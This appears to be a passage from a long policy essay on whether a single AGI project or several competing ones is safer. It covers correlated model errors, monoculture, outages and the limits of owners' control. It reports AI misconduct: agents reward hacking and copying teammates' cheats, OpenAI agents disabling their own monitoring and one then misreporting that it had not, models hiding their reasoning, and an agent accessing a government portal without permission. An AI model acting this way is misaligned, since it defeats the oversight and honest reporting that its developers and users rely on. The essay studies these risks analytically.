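Having many sellers is a limited check, because none of them could train a replacement if the trainer withheld its next model. Forethought's plan is stronger because some of its checks are physical. The United States could ignore a vote, but it could not order the Netherlands to export more chipmaking machines. Refusing to export them would work slowly and would not affect chips already running, whereas kill switches would work immediately if nobody had disabled them.

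An inspectorate would not have to be the only check, because it would leave several developers able to build comparable AI and so to check one another. But those developers could also race. Ending the race by allowing only one developer to train such AI would also remove this check, which helps explain why Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought think merging Western projects would probably be bad on balance. Letting a few developers train AI under common limits seems a better compromise, provided the limits slow them all down.

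### Nuclear precedents and software

Nuclear history has influenced both sides of this debate. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop advanced AI. The following February the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People who want international oversight more often cite the IAEA.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the comparison with nuclear weapons useful as a warning about giving individuals too much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the heads of AI companies decide whether to release models that could harm millions of people, though that harm would come later, through people who misused the models. Gibbons also cites experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful technology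 that anyone can use and improve.

The Manhattan Project had one customer, the military, and its product had no commercial market. AGI would probably have mainly commercial uses, which is why Forethought thinks Intelsat is a useful addition to the usual models. But Intelsat is an imperfect match too. Armed forces had their own satellite systems, so members could share the commercial network without sharing the most sensitive technology, whereas a single AGI might do both commercial and military work. A member might also be able to use AGI to take over the consortium, which no member could have done with a telephone satellite.

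Software is harder to inspect than uranium because inspectors can weigh uranium but cannot easily track copies of a model. They could instead count chips and measure electricity use, which might reveal the largest training runs. Forethought's draft treaty would require permission for any run above 10^27 calculations. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given capability every year, a model that once needed 10^27 calculations would need only 10^26 after about three years and four months, and developers could train it without permission. Forethought would let the project change the threshold, but a lower one would cover many more data centres.

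Nuclear power stations may be a better comparison for daily safety. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. Governments could apply this approach to one laboratory or many, because it concerns how each laboratory operates.

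### What existed by December 2026

By early December 2026, no government or company had publicly begun building a merged laboratory, an Intelsat for AGI or a single trainer for many sellers. Governments and companies were working on standards and oversight for separate developers. This approach is closest to the inspectorate but mostly lacks its power to stop anyone.

The companies' main effort is the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Hassabis, who modelled it on the industry body that oversees American brokers. The three companies want to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to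 win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Its founders have not announced any enforcement powers, and Huxiu reports that they disagree about whether it should test models itself.

OpenAI's November proposal for limits on superintelligence goes further, but Constantin notes that it does not set the first limit. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives every correct next word a probability of 1 in 20, its perplexity is 20, and a better model might score 10. The measure is simple, and scores can be compared if everyone uses the same text. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its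 predictions of ordinary text, so a company might stay within the limit and still build a far more capable agent.

Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the US Commerce Department intervene in the training or use of models that could cause over $1 billion in losses, or kill or seriously injure 50 people. Anthropic also plans to propose a policy on the speed of AI research by 15 January 2027, or explain why it has not. Neither the bill nor the plan commits Anthropic to slowing down now.

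Governments have made uneven progress:

- The United States has a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, as described in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has told laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But it has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out.
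- California passed a transparency law for frontier developers in 2025 and is now working out how to implement it, the subject of Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*.
- Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with their developers but is not trying to impose requirements, as it explains in AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others have also signed ten principles that grew out of a meeting with King Charles, as reported by LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.
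- Twenty-one countries and the European Union called for international oversight in September, but they have not created an inspectorate.

Australia has announced a regulator with compulsory powers. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, reports that legislation expected in early 2027 would require rapid incident reports and independent evaluations, although the government has not yet specified the penalties. The plan followed a June incident in which an OpenAI agent accessed a Medicare statistics portal without permission. The new regulator could punish a company for breaking Australian law, but it would need the United States' agreement to inspect a data centre in Texas.

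## Would one system fail all at once, and would several fail separately?

Every arrangement in the previous section keeps at least one point of control, which may also be a single point of failure. Adding systems may not remove that risk, just as a second bridge into a town doesn't help if the same flood destroys both. Whether several AI systems would be safer than one depends on how many have to fail to cause a disaster and whether they fail for the same reasons.

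### How many failures does a disaster take?

Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of failing badly over some period. If the world relies on three such systems instead of one, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1³, or 0.1%, while the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. Using three systems therefore cuts the risk of disaster a hundredfold if all of them must fail to cause one, but nearly triples it if one failure is enough.

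Having several AIs would protect against some disasters but might not protect against others. A hospital that uses AI to read scans can switch suppliers, so it loses the service only if every supplier fails at once. But if one AI escaped control and released a deadly virus, two others that remained under control might be unable to stop it. Bostrom has a similar fear about people, that in a vulnerable world one malicious person could destroy civilisation.

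Real systems are rarely independent. Several can fail at once because they share a flaw or a dependency, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose half of each system's 10% risk comes from a shared cause. That cause then has a 5% chance of bringing down all three together. If it doesn't, each system fails independently with a probability of about 5.3%, which keeps its total risk at 10%.

| Disaster happens if | One system | Three independent systems | Three systems with half the risk shared |
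| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All fail | 10% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Most fail | 10% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| At least one fails | 10% | 27.1% | 19.2% |

The shared cause makes it fifty times more likely that all three fail. Adding more systems hardly helps, because even a thousand of them would still have a 5% chance of failing together. But the shared cause also makes it less likely that at least one fails, because more of the failures coincide. If one failure is enough for disaster, it is better for the systems to be alike, and better still to have only one.

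Critics and defenders of a single AGI disagree partly because they have different disasters in mind. Critics who warn about a single point of failure are mostly thinking of disasters that a working backup would prevent, while defenders who worry about the least careful of many developers are thinking of disasters that one bad system could cause by itself.

### How alike are different models' mistakes?

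Researchers can estimate how much AI models have in common by giving them the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this with over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In another dataset, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with more options, and the figures were 42% and 13%.

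Models from the same developer or with the same basic architecture made more similar mistakes. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even if different companies had built them. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

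Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found, across 130 models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the similarity score subtracts the agreement expected by chance. For example, if two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If the actual figure is 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity score is 0.5. The study used a refined version of this score that also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are.

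This is a problem for plans to have AI systems check one another. Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' answers, and the graders gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own. The effect remained after they controlled for each model's accuracy.

Larger panels of models do not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items,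 whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed at once, the measure that matters most for a single point of failure. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted only about 2%. Chen shows that correlations between pairs cannot fully determine how often a whole group fails, because two groups can have identical correlations but different shared causes. Finding out whether all the world's AIs might fail together therefore requires testing them all on the same cases.

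Chen's results also suggest that the example with half the risk shared is fairly realistic. In that example, failures in any two systems have a correlation of about 0.47. Chen measured average correlations between 0.25 and 0.53, depending on the test.

Whether all the models failed together depended heavily on the format of the questions. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong, probably because, with so many models, at least one would guess correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the questions, every model got the same ten wrong. Most important decisions don't come with a list of options, so multiple-choice tests may make a group of AIs look safer than it is.

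### Does mixing developers help?

Mixing models from different developers helps somewhat. Engineers have long tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the output. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested this with twelve AI models and 224 programming problems. Combining programs from different models worked better than combining several from one model, but voting brought less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a more encouraging experiment, in which a vote among three AI-written programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131. But it warns that coming from different companies is weak evidence that models fail independently. Companies train on much of the same public text, build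 on the same earlier models and judge their models by the same tests.

In a vote, good models can also lose to a majority of worse ones. On questions about Colombian law, the best of 15 models was right 90.5% of the time, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one model was right 98.4% of the time.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why diversity can bring so little. Suppose two checkers wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ. The chance that both accept the same false claim is

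p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same 4.2% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each checker's error rate to 7% lowers it to 2.8%. A second checker from another company may therefore be a bad choice if it is noticeably less accurate.

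Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models from five families, using simple classifiers that label claims as true or false based on a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims classified as true for both models fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

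They also found a way to detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Researchers can show both checkers a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both confidently accept only the false claim, their agreement looks the same as agreement on the truth.

Not all claims that AI models are alike have held up. A 2025 study asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. Their answers seemed to contain just two ideas, a river and a weaver, and the study described this as an "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found that 80% of the answers used a river, but the rest contained many other ideas. They also criticised the original study for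 having no human answers to compare with. Their results leave open whether the hivemind exists, but are a reason not to treat every similarity between models as a dangerous monoculture.

The studies of shared errors have limits too. Models may share some errors because the questions are too hard for any current model, and better models would not make those errors. In Kohli's study, however, the difficulty of the questions explained only a small part of the overlap. A more serious limit is that the errors studied are mostly exam mistakes. A misaligned AI might answer every question correctly and still pursue the wrong aims, and models that share gaps in knowledge need not share bad aims.

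### When everyone chooses the best model

In a monoculture, many users rely on the same or very similar systems. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field contains the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even in normal times, although the farming analogy implies that it is efficient then and dangerous only when something unexpected happens.

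In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. The firms choose in a random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate according to its ranking. A firm can make its own ranking or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under fairly general conditions, there is always an algorithm that each firm would choose regardless of the other's choice, even though the two would hire better people overall if neither used it.

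This can happen because the firm that chooses second can benefit from a fresh ranking. If both firms use the algorithm, that firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. If they judge separately, it may have a different favourite, and on average a fresh ranking's favourite is better than the old ranking's runner-up. The paradox disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, since a perfect ranking would give the two firms the two best candidates.

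According to the theory, competition may not preserve variety. Each firm gains by switching to a slightly better model, but others share the loss of an independent opinion. Thousands of companies could therefore end up relying on one AI model without anyone planning it. Governments that wanted variety might have to pay for it or require it.

Other work is more favourable to monoculture. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that, in a different model of a hiring market, monoculture seemed to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the common objection that a shared algorithm would shut some people out of every job. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will go without a job however many algorithms the employers use. A shared algorithm might make discrimination easier to find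 and correct, because there would be only one ranking to examine.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that several algorithms provide more information than one equally good algorithm. But they point out that one organisation could combine them into a single system, which could do at least as well as the separate ones. They are unsure whether this is feasible. The voting results suggest that it would be difficult, because the builder needs a way to tell which algorithm is right when they disagree.

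A single AGI project could train several models on different data, by different methods, and have them check one another. Its models might vary more than those of five competing companies that all copied the most successful design. However, the same managers would choose every model's aims, so a bad decision by them could make all the models fail together, despite their technical differences.

### Failures that spread

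Systems can also fail together because one failure causes the next. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task, and not to write code aimed at particular tests. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

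In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' earlier work, which labelled each piece as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that could see only honest work.

On these figures, assuming that two agents act independently could badly underestimate how often both cheat. If each cheats 7% of the time and neither influences the other, both cheat about 0.5% of the time. If the second can see the first one's accepted work and copies it 94% of the time, both cheat about 6.6% of the time, 13 times as often.

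Catching the cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the file, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated anyway. A warning from an honest agent worked better, as long as it came before the cheat was approved. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the file contained an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the file said the cheat had been accepted.

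Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. Agents moved on to another problem with an empty file but in the same conversation. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared. Restarting agents might therefore limit how much cheating carries over.

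Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. In each network, one agent always cheated and 64 always behaved honestly. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On the networks' second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

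All the agents in these networks ran on the same OpenAI model, so they formed a monoculture. Their shared instructions were another common cause of failure. In one experiment, adding a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat. Without that sentence, and with nothing in the shared file, 4 of 68 team members cheated. A company that gave a million agents the same badly chosen sentence could cause this kind of failure across all of them.

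Other models responded differently. Seeing one accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% in a newer OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat. A different study, which Vaid cites, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so Anthropic's models are not always more resistant. But the results suggest that models which make similar mistakes in exams can still differ greatly in how they respond to a chance to cheat. A network that mixed several developers' models might contain some agents that refused to pass the cheat on. Vaid did not test a mixed network, and every task was a programming problem, so it is too early to say how much mixing models would help.

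### Shared suppliers and real outages

Companies can depend on the same supplier without realising how many others do. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. These organisations ran separate systems, and some were competitors, but all had installed the same security product. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

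Fewer than 1% of Windows computers crashed, but other services relied on many of them. AI could become more deeply embedded than any security product. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models, infrastructure or ways of making decisions. It adds that this would not by itself be an existential disaster.

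The market for AI models is already concentrated. At the end of 2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of the language-model services businesses used through programming interfaces. Competing AI companies also share suppliers. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, so a war or earthquake there could hold back every large developer at once. Existing data centres would keep running, so the effect would be a shortage of new chips, not a sudden failure.

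OpenAI has had outages that affected all its main services. On 11 December 2024 ChatGPT, the company's programming interface and its video generator Sora were unavailable or badly disrupted for more than four hours. OpenAI traced the problem to a new monitoring service that overloaded the software managing its servers. Its models were working normally, but people couldn't reach them. Customers with access to another company's model could switch.

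Switching to another company's system during an outage works only if that company has capacity to spare. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity all had problems. TechCrunch suggested that people leaving ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two. If so, one company's failure was enough to strain the others, even without a shared flaw.

People can easily see a common cause where there may be none. Several technology outages happened close together in November 2026, for example, but nobody has shown that they were linked.

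All these outages were survivable because people and equipment outside the failed system could repair it. CrowdStrike's customers did not need CrowdStrike's permission to restart their computers. If an AI controlled the power supply, the communications network and the machines technicians needed to repair it, its failure could also prevent the repair.

### Does a single system get a second attempt?

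The makers of a sole ruling AI would have to align it the first time, because nobody could replace it. If there were many AIs of similar power, people could survive a bad one, work out what had gone wrong and build the next one better. This may be the most important version of the single-point-of-failure objection, because people have rarely solved a hard engineering problem without learning from failures. Alignment researchers in 2015 could hardly have worked out how to align GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, because they had seen nothing like it. Developers learned to make such models behave reasonably well by training earlier ones and correcting their faults.

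However, surviving a bad AI is only useful if people learn from it. Suppose a lone ruling AI has a 30% chance of being disastrously misaligned. In a plural world, suppose each new generation has a 30% chance of including an AI that bad, but the other AIs contain it nine times out of ten. The risk of disaster is then 3% per generation. If nobody learns, the total risk over ten generations is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, which is hardly better than having one ruler. If developers learn enough to halve the risk each generation, the total is about 6%.

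Learning also requires failures that people can see. If a misaligned AI behaved well until it was strong enough to win, developers would learn nothing from its earlier versions, or would gain false confidence. Sharing lessons can make each system safer, but it can also make all of them more likely to fail together. If every developer adopted the same apparently successful safety method, a hidden flaw in it would affect all their systems.

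Defenders of a single project can reply that it would also get many attempts. It could train hundreds of models before giving any of them much power. It could release each new model to a few users, then to more, and stop if something went wrong. It could also keep earlier versions to go back to, and off switches that the AI could not reach. After the 2024 crash, CrowdStrike promised to send similar updates to a small number of computers first. It learned this from its own failure rather than a competitor's, although its customers could have left if it had not changed.

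A single project might even have more time for such tests because it would have no competitors. If there were several rivals, the least careful one could cause a disaster on its own.

But however long a project spends testing an AI, it can't safely test how the AI behaves once people are no longer able to stop it. Keeping an older copy as a backup is no use if the current AI can prevent anyone from restoring it, and the older copy may have the same flaw if the flaw came from the training method.

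The risk therefore depends mostly on whether the project ever gives its AI power that nobody can take back. Until then, the project can make as many attempts as a group of competitors, and perhaps more careful ones. A project that wanted only a longer lead over China could stop before that point. Stopping would be much harder for anyone who wanted an AI to run a singleton, because an AI that people could still switch off and replace would not be the highest authority.

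## Does holding the only system mean controlling it?

A project that plans to stop before its AI becomes unstoppable has to be able to control the AI in practice. Some critics think the owner of a single AGI would have much less control than it appeared to have. If they are right, a responsible owner would not be enough to make the system safe. But the fear of an all-powerful owner would also be partly mistaken, because an owner could not rule the world through an AGI it did not control.

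### Formal and effective control

Formal control consists of ownership, legal authority and physical means such as an off switch. Effective control is the ability to predict what a system will do, judge whether that is acceptable, and change it if not.

A company can have an AI system without much control over how its output is used. In May 2026, Starbucks in South Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a generative AI tool allegedly wrote the slogan, which many people thought mocked the country's democracy movement. Seven people had reportedly taken part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed without opening the attachments, nobody raised the history, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without submitting it for approval. The company dismissed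 its chief executive.

Older definitions of control often equate it with authority, such as a commander's authority over subordinate units. Chin and colleagues instead define it as the ability to set achievable goals, which would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. This requires four things:

- The controller can set goals and change them.
- It has a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening.
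- It has enough different responses for the problems it meets.
- The parts of its system pursue goals that fit together.

By this definition, an owner who can only switch an AI off has a veto, but may have little say over what the AI achieves. It also follows that nobody has absolute control over anything. A shepherd with a good dog controls a flock without directing each sheep. Critics therefore need to show that an AGI's owner would lose control of the things that matter most, such as whether it obeys an order to stop, and not only that the owner could not follow its every action.

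### Judging work that nobody understands

An owner can correct an AI's mistakes only after noticing them. Suppose an AI submits 1,000 plans, of which 20 would do serious harm. Reviewers who recognise 95% of harmful plans will approve one of the 20. If the plans become so complicated that the reviewers recognise only half of the harmful ones, they will approve ten, even though they have the same authority as before. They could reject everything they didn't understand, but they would lose most of the benefit of having a superintelligence.

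Deception would make an AI harder to control, because an AI seeking approval for a harmful plan would design it to look harmless. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, quotes a researcher who expects models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully". If they could, many present safeguards would stop working.

However, checking work can be much easier than doing it. Mathematicians failed for more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, until Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994. Other mathematicians could check his proof step by step without being able to find it themselves. Engineers can also test a new battery without knowing how an AI thought of it.

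Oversight is hardest when nobody can quickly test an AI's work. A plan for reorganising an economy might take twenty years to fail, and a new method of training AI might introduce a flaw that appears only in later models. Overseers could ask other AIs to check such work, but models often miss the same flaws.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt it. They warn that there is no agreed way to measure either. A growing gap does not prove that control has failed, since the safeguards may still have some margin, but even a constant gap may already be unsafe.

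### Reports from inside OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has found that owning both an AI and its monitoring system doesn't guarantee that the monitoring stays on. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases that the company disclosed in October. In one, an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching old conversations, and treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other, an agent moving a program to a new setup removed the program's connection to the monitor, then told the user that it had not.

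Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) describes two cases in which agents weakened safeguards during internal coding tasks. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent is too determined to finish its task, but that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. OpenAI did not consider these its most severe cases.

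In Chin and colleagues' terms, OpenAI lost some of its ability to sense what its agents were doing. It kept control at a higher level, since it discovered both changes and began making the monitoring harder to disable. But a developer discovers only the failures that leave a trace, so the two known cases are a poor guide to the total number.

Mills reports that more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said unreleased models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Developers have monitored models partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced models have sometimes hidden that reasoning or written a misleading "cover story". Insiders disagree about whether researchers can solve these problems, and some think the companies should stop training new models.

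Some people at the companies have suggested keeping the most powerful models for internal use. Fewer people would then have access to the models, but the companies wouldn't necessarily control them any better. Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

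Mills's sources are anonymous and describe the tests only in general terms, so it is hard to tell how badly containment failed, but the two accounts are good evidence that a developer can own an AI without fully controlling it. They are much weaker evidence about how many developers there should be. Both companies have competitors, and a sole developer might have had more time to fix these problems, or less outside pressure to admit them. If two developers have the same difficulty, ten developers could mean ten AIs that are not fully controlled.

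### A switch that nobody can afford to use

An off switch works only if its owner is willing to use it. Suppose officials are warned that an AI may be dangerous. Let p be the chance that the warning is right, L the harm done if they ignore a correct warning, and S the harm done by switching the AI off. Switching it off makes sense when pL > S. If L is 1,000 and hardly anyone relies on the AI, S might be 1, so officials should act on a warning that has more than a 0.1% chance of being right. Once hospitals, farms and power stations all depend on the AI, S might be 300. Officials would then need to be more than 30% sure, even though the switch and their right to use it have not changed.

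S may also rise because people forget how to manage without the AI. Chin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant until researchers removed it without warning. These people then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had an assistant. Chin and colleagues also cite research suggesting that doctors who regularly used AI during bowel examinations became worse at finding growths that can turn into cancer.

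The payments company Klarna reversed its dependence on an AI assistant in time. It had reported that the assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and it had greatly slowed its hiring. The assistant answered routine questions quickly, but service on unusual ones got much worse, and Klarna had to start recruiting again. It was able to because plenty of people still knew how to do the job. A country that had relied on one AI to run its electricity grid for thirty years might find nobody qualified to hire.

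People can lose a skill without losing control. Few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but they can buy matches, which work better. Chin and colleagues suggest giving AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps and keeping a fallback for anything essential. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people, who may still be able to replace the AI or change the arrangement. But a fallback costs money every year and may never be needed, so governments and companies would be tempted to let it decay.

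Having several AIs would make it less disruptive to switch off any one of them. If five suppliers shared the work and the other four could take over most of a failed supplier's share, S might fall from 300 to 20. Officials could then act on a warning with a 2% chance of being right. But if the warning concerned a flaw in all five, officials would have to switch them all off, and S would be 300 again. Competition might also increase society's dependence on AI as a whole, because a company that paid human staff to stay in practice would have higher costs than its rivals.

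### What the centre doesn't know

An obedient AI could still serve its owner badly if the owner knew too little about the places it affected. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). A panel of experts might be trusted with scientific knowledge, but much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers and an estate agent who knows about short-lived opportunities.

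People can't easily send this knowledge to a central office as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter. Suppose one port has room on its ships for 80 tonnes but only 20 tonnes of cargo waiting, while another has 80 tonnes waiting and room for 20. Only 40 tonnes can leave, but a ministry that sees only national totals will find 100 tonnes of cargo and 100 tonnes of space, and conclude that all the cargo can leave.

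Hayek's solution was to leave decisions to the people on the spot, who could learn from prices what they needed to know about everywhere else. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, most of them without needing to know why it has become scarce.

The political scientist James C. Scott added in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that officials often change places to make them easier to measure. German foresters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, which they could count and harvest easily. The first crop did well, but later ones grew poorly, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and the mix of species that kept the soil healthy. Villagers had used the old woods for grazing, firewood and medicine, none of which appeared in the foresters' accounts. Scott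 argued that grand plans fail when they ignore the practical knowledge that people gain through experience and often cannot write down.

The obvious reply is that a superintelligence might know what no ministry could. It could read sensors in every field and talk to billions of people a day. It could put a copy of itself in each port to make decisions on the spot while in touch with every other port. It would not need to simplify a forest if it could track every tree. Hayek conceded that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to reach the solution that prices produce.

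People might still exaggerate their needs to get more resources, as Soviet factory managers did, and they often don't know what they want until they have to choose. Collecting enough information to plan an economy would also require extensive surveillance. But a superintelligence might overcome these problems, and its owner could avoid many of them by leaving markets alone. Hayek argued against central planning, which having a single AGI doesn't require.

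The reply is a more convincing defence of the AI's competence than of its owners' control. As the AI got better at solving Hayek's problem, it would become harder to oversee. If it knew a million relevant facts about every town, its owners would be even less able to judge its decisions. They would have to rely on its summaries, which would leave out details just as national statistics do.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

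The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), described a mathematical limit on control in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs as many different responses as there are disturbances it must counter. A heating system that copes with an ordinary winter will fail in a blizzard if it can't produce enough heat.

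Ashby's law uses entropy, written H, which measures variety in bits. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to find out which one has happened. Let D be the disturbance, R the controller's response and E the outcome. If the controller chooses its response with full knowledge of the disturbance, then

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

The outcome can be steady, with H(E) close to zero, only if the responses are about as varied as the disturbances. Suppose that, for any given response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Anyone who knows the response and the outcome can then work out the disturbance, so the two together must contain at least as much information as the disturbance does.

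For example, suppose a dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and should point to 0. A jolt moves the pointer forward by 0 to 7 notches, each equally likely. The controller sees the jolt and can either do nothing or turn the pointer back four notches. Its best policy is to turn the pointer back after any jolt of four or more notches, so the pointer always ends up between 0 and 3. The jolts have 3 bits of variety, the responses have 1, and the outcomes have the remaining 2. A controller that could turn the pointer back by any number of notches would return it to 0 every time.

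People overseeing a superintelligence would be like the controller with two responses. The AI could do an enormous number of things, but they could only approve or reject its plans, or leave it on or switch it off. A switch with two positions provides at most 1 bit of variety, and about 0.08 bits if its owners use it only 1% of the time. Chin and colleagues distinguish the variety a system has in principle from its effective variety, which covers only what it will actually do, so an off switch that nobody dares to use has no effective variety.

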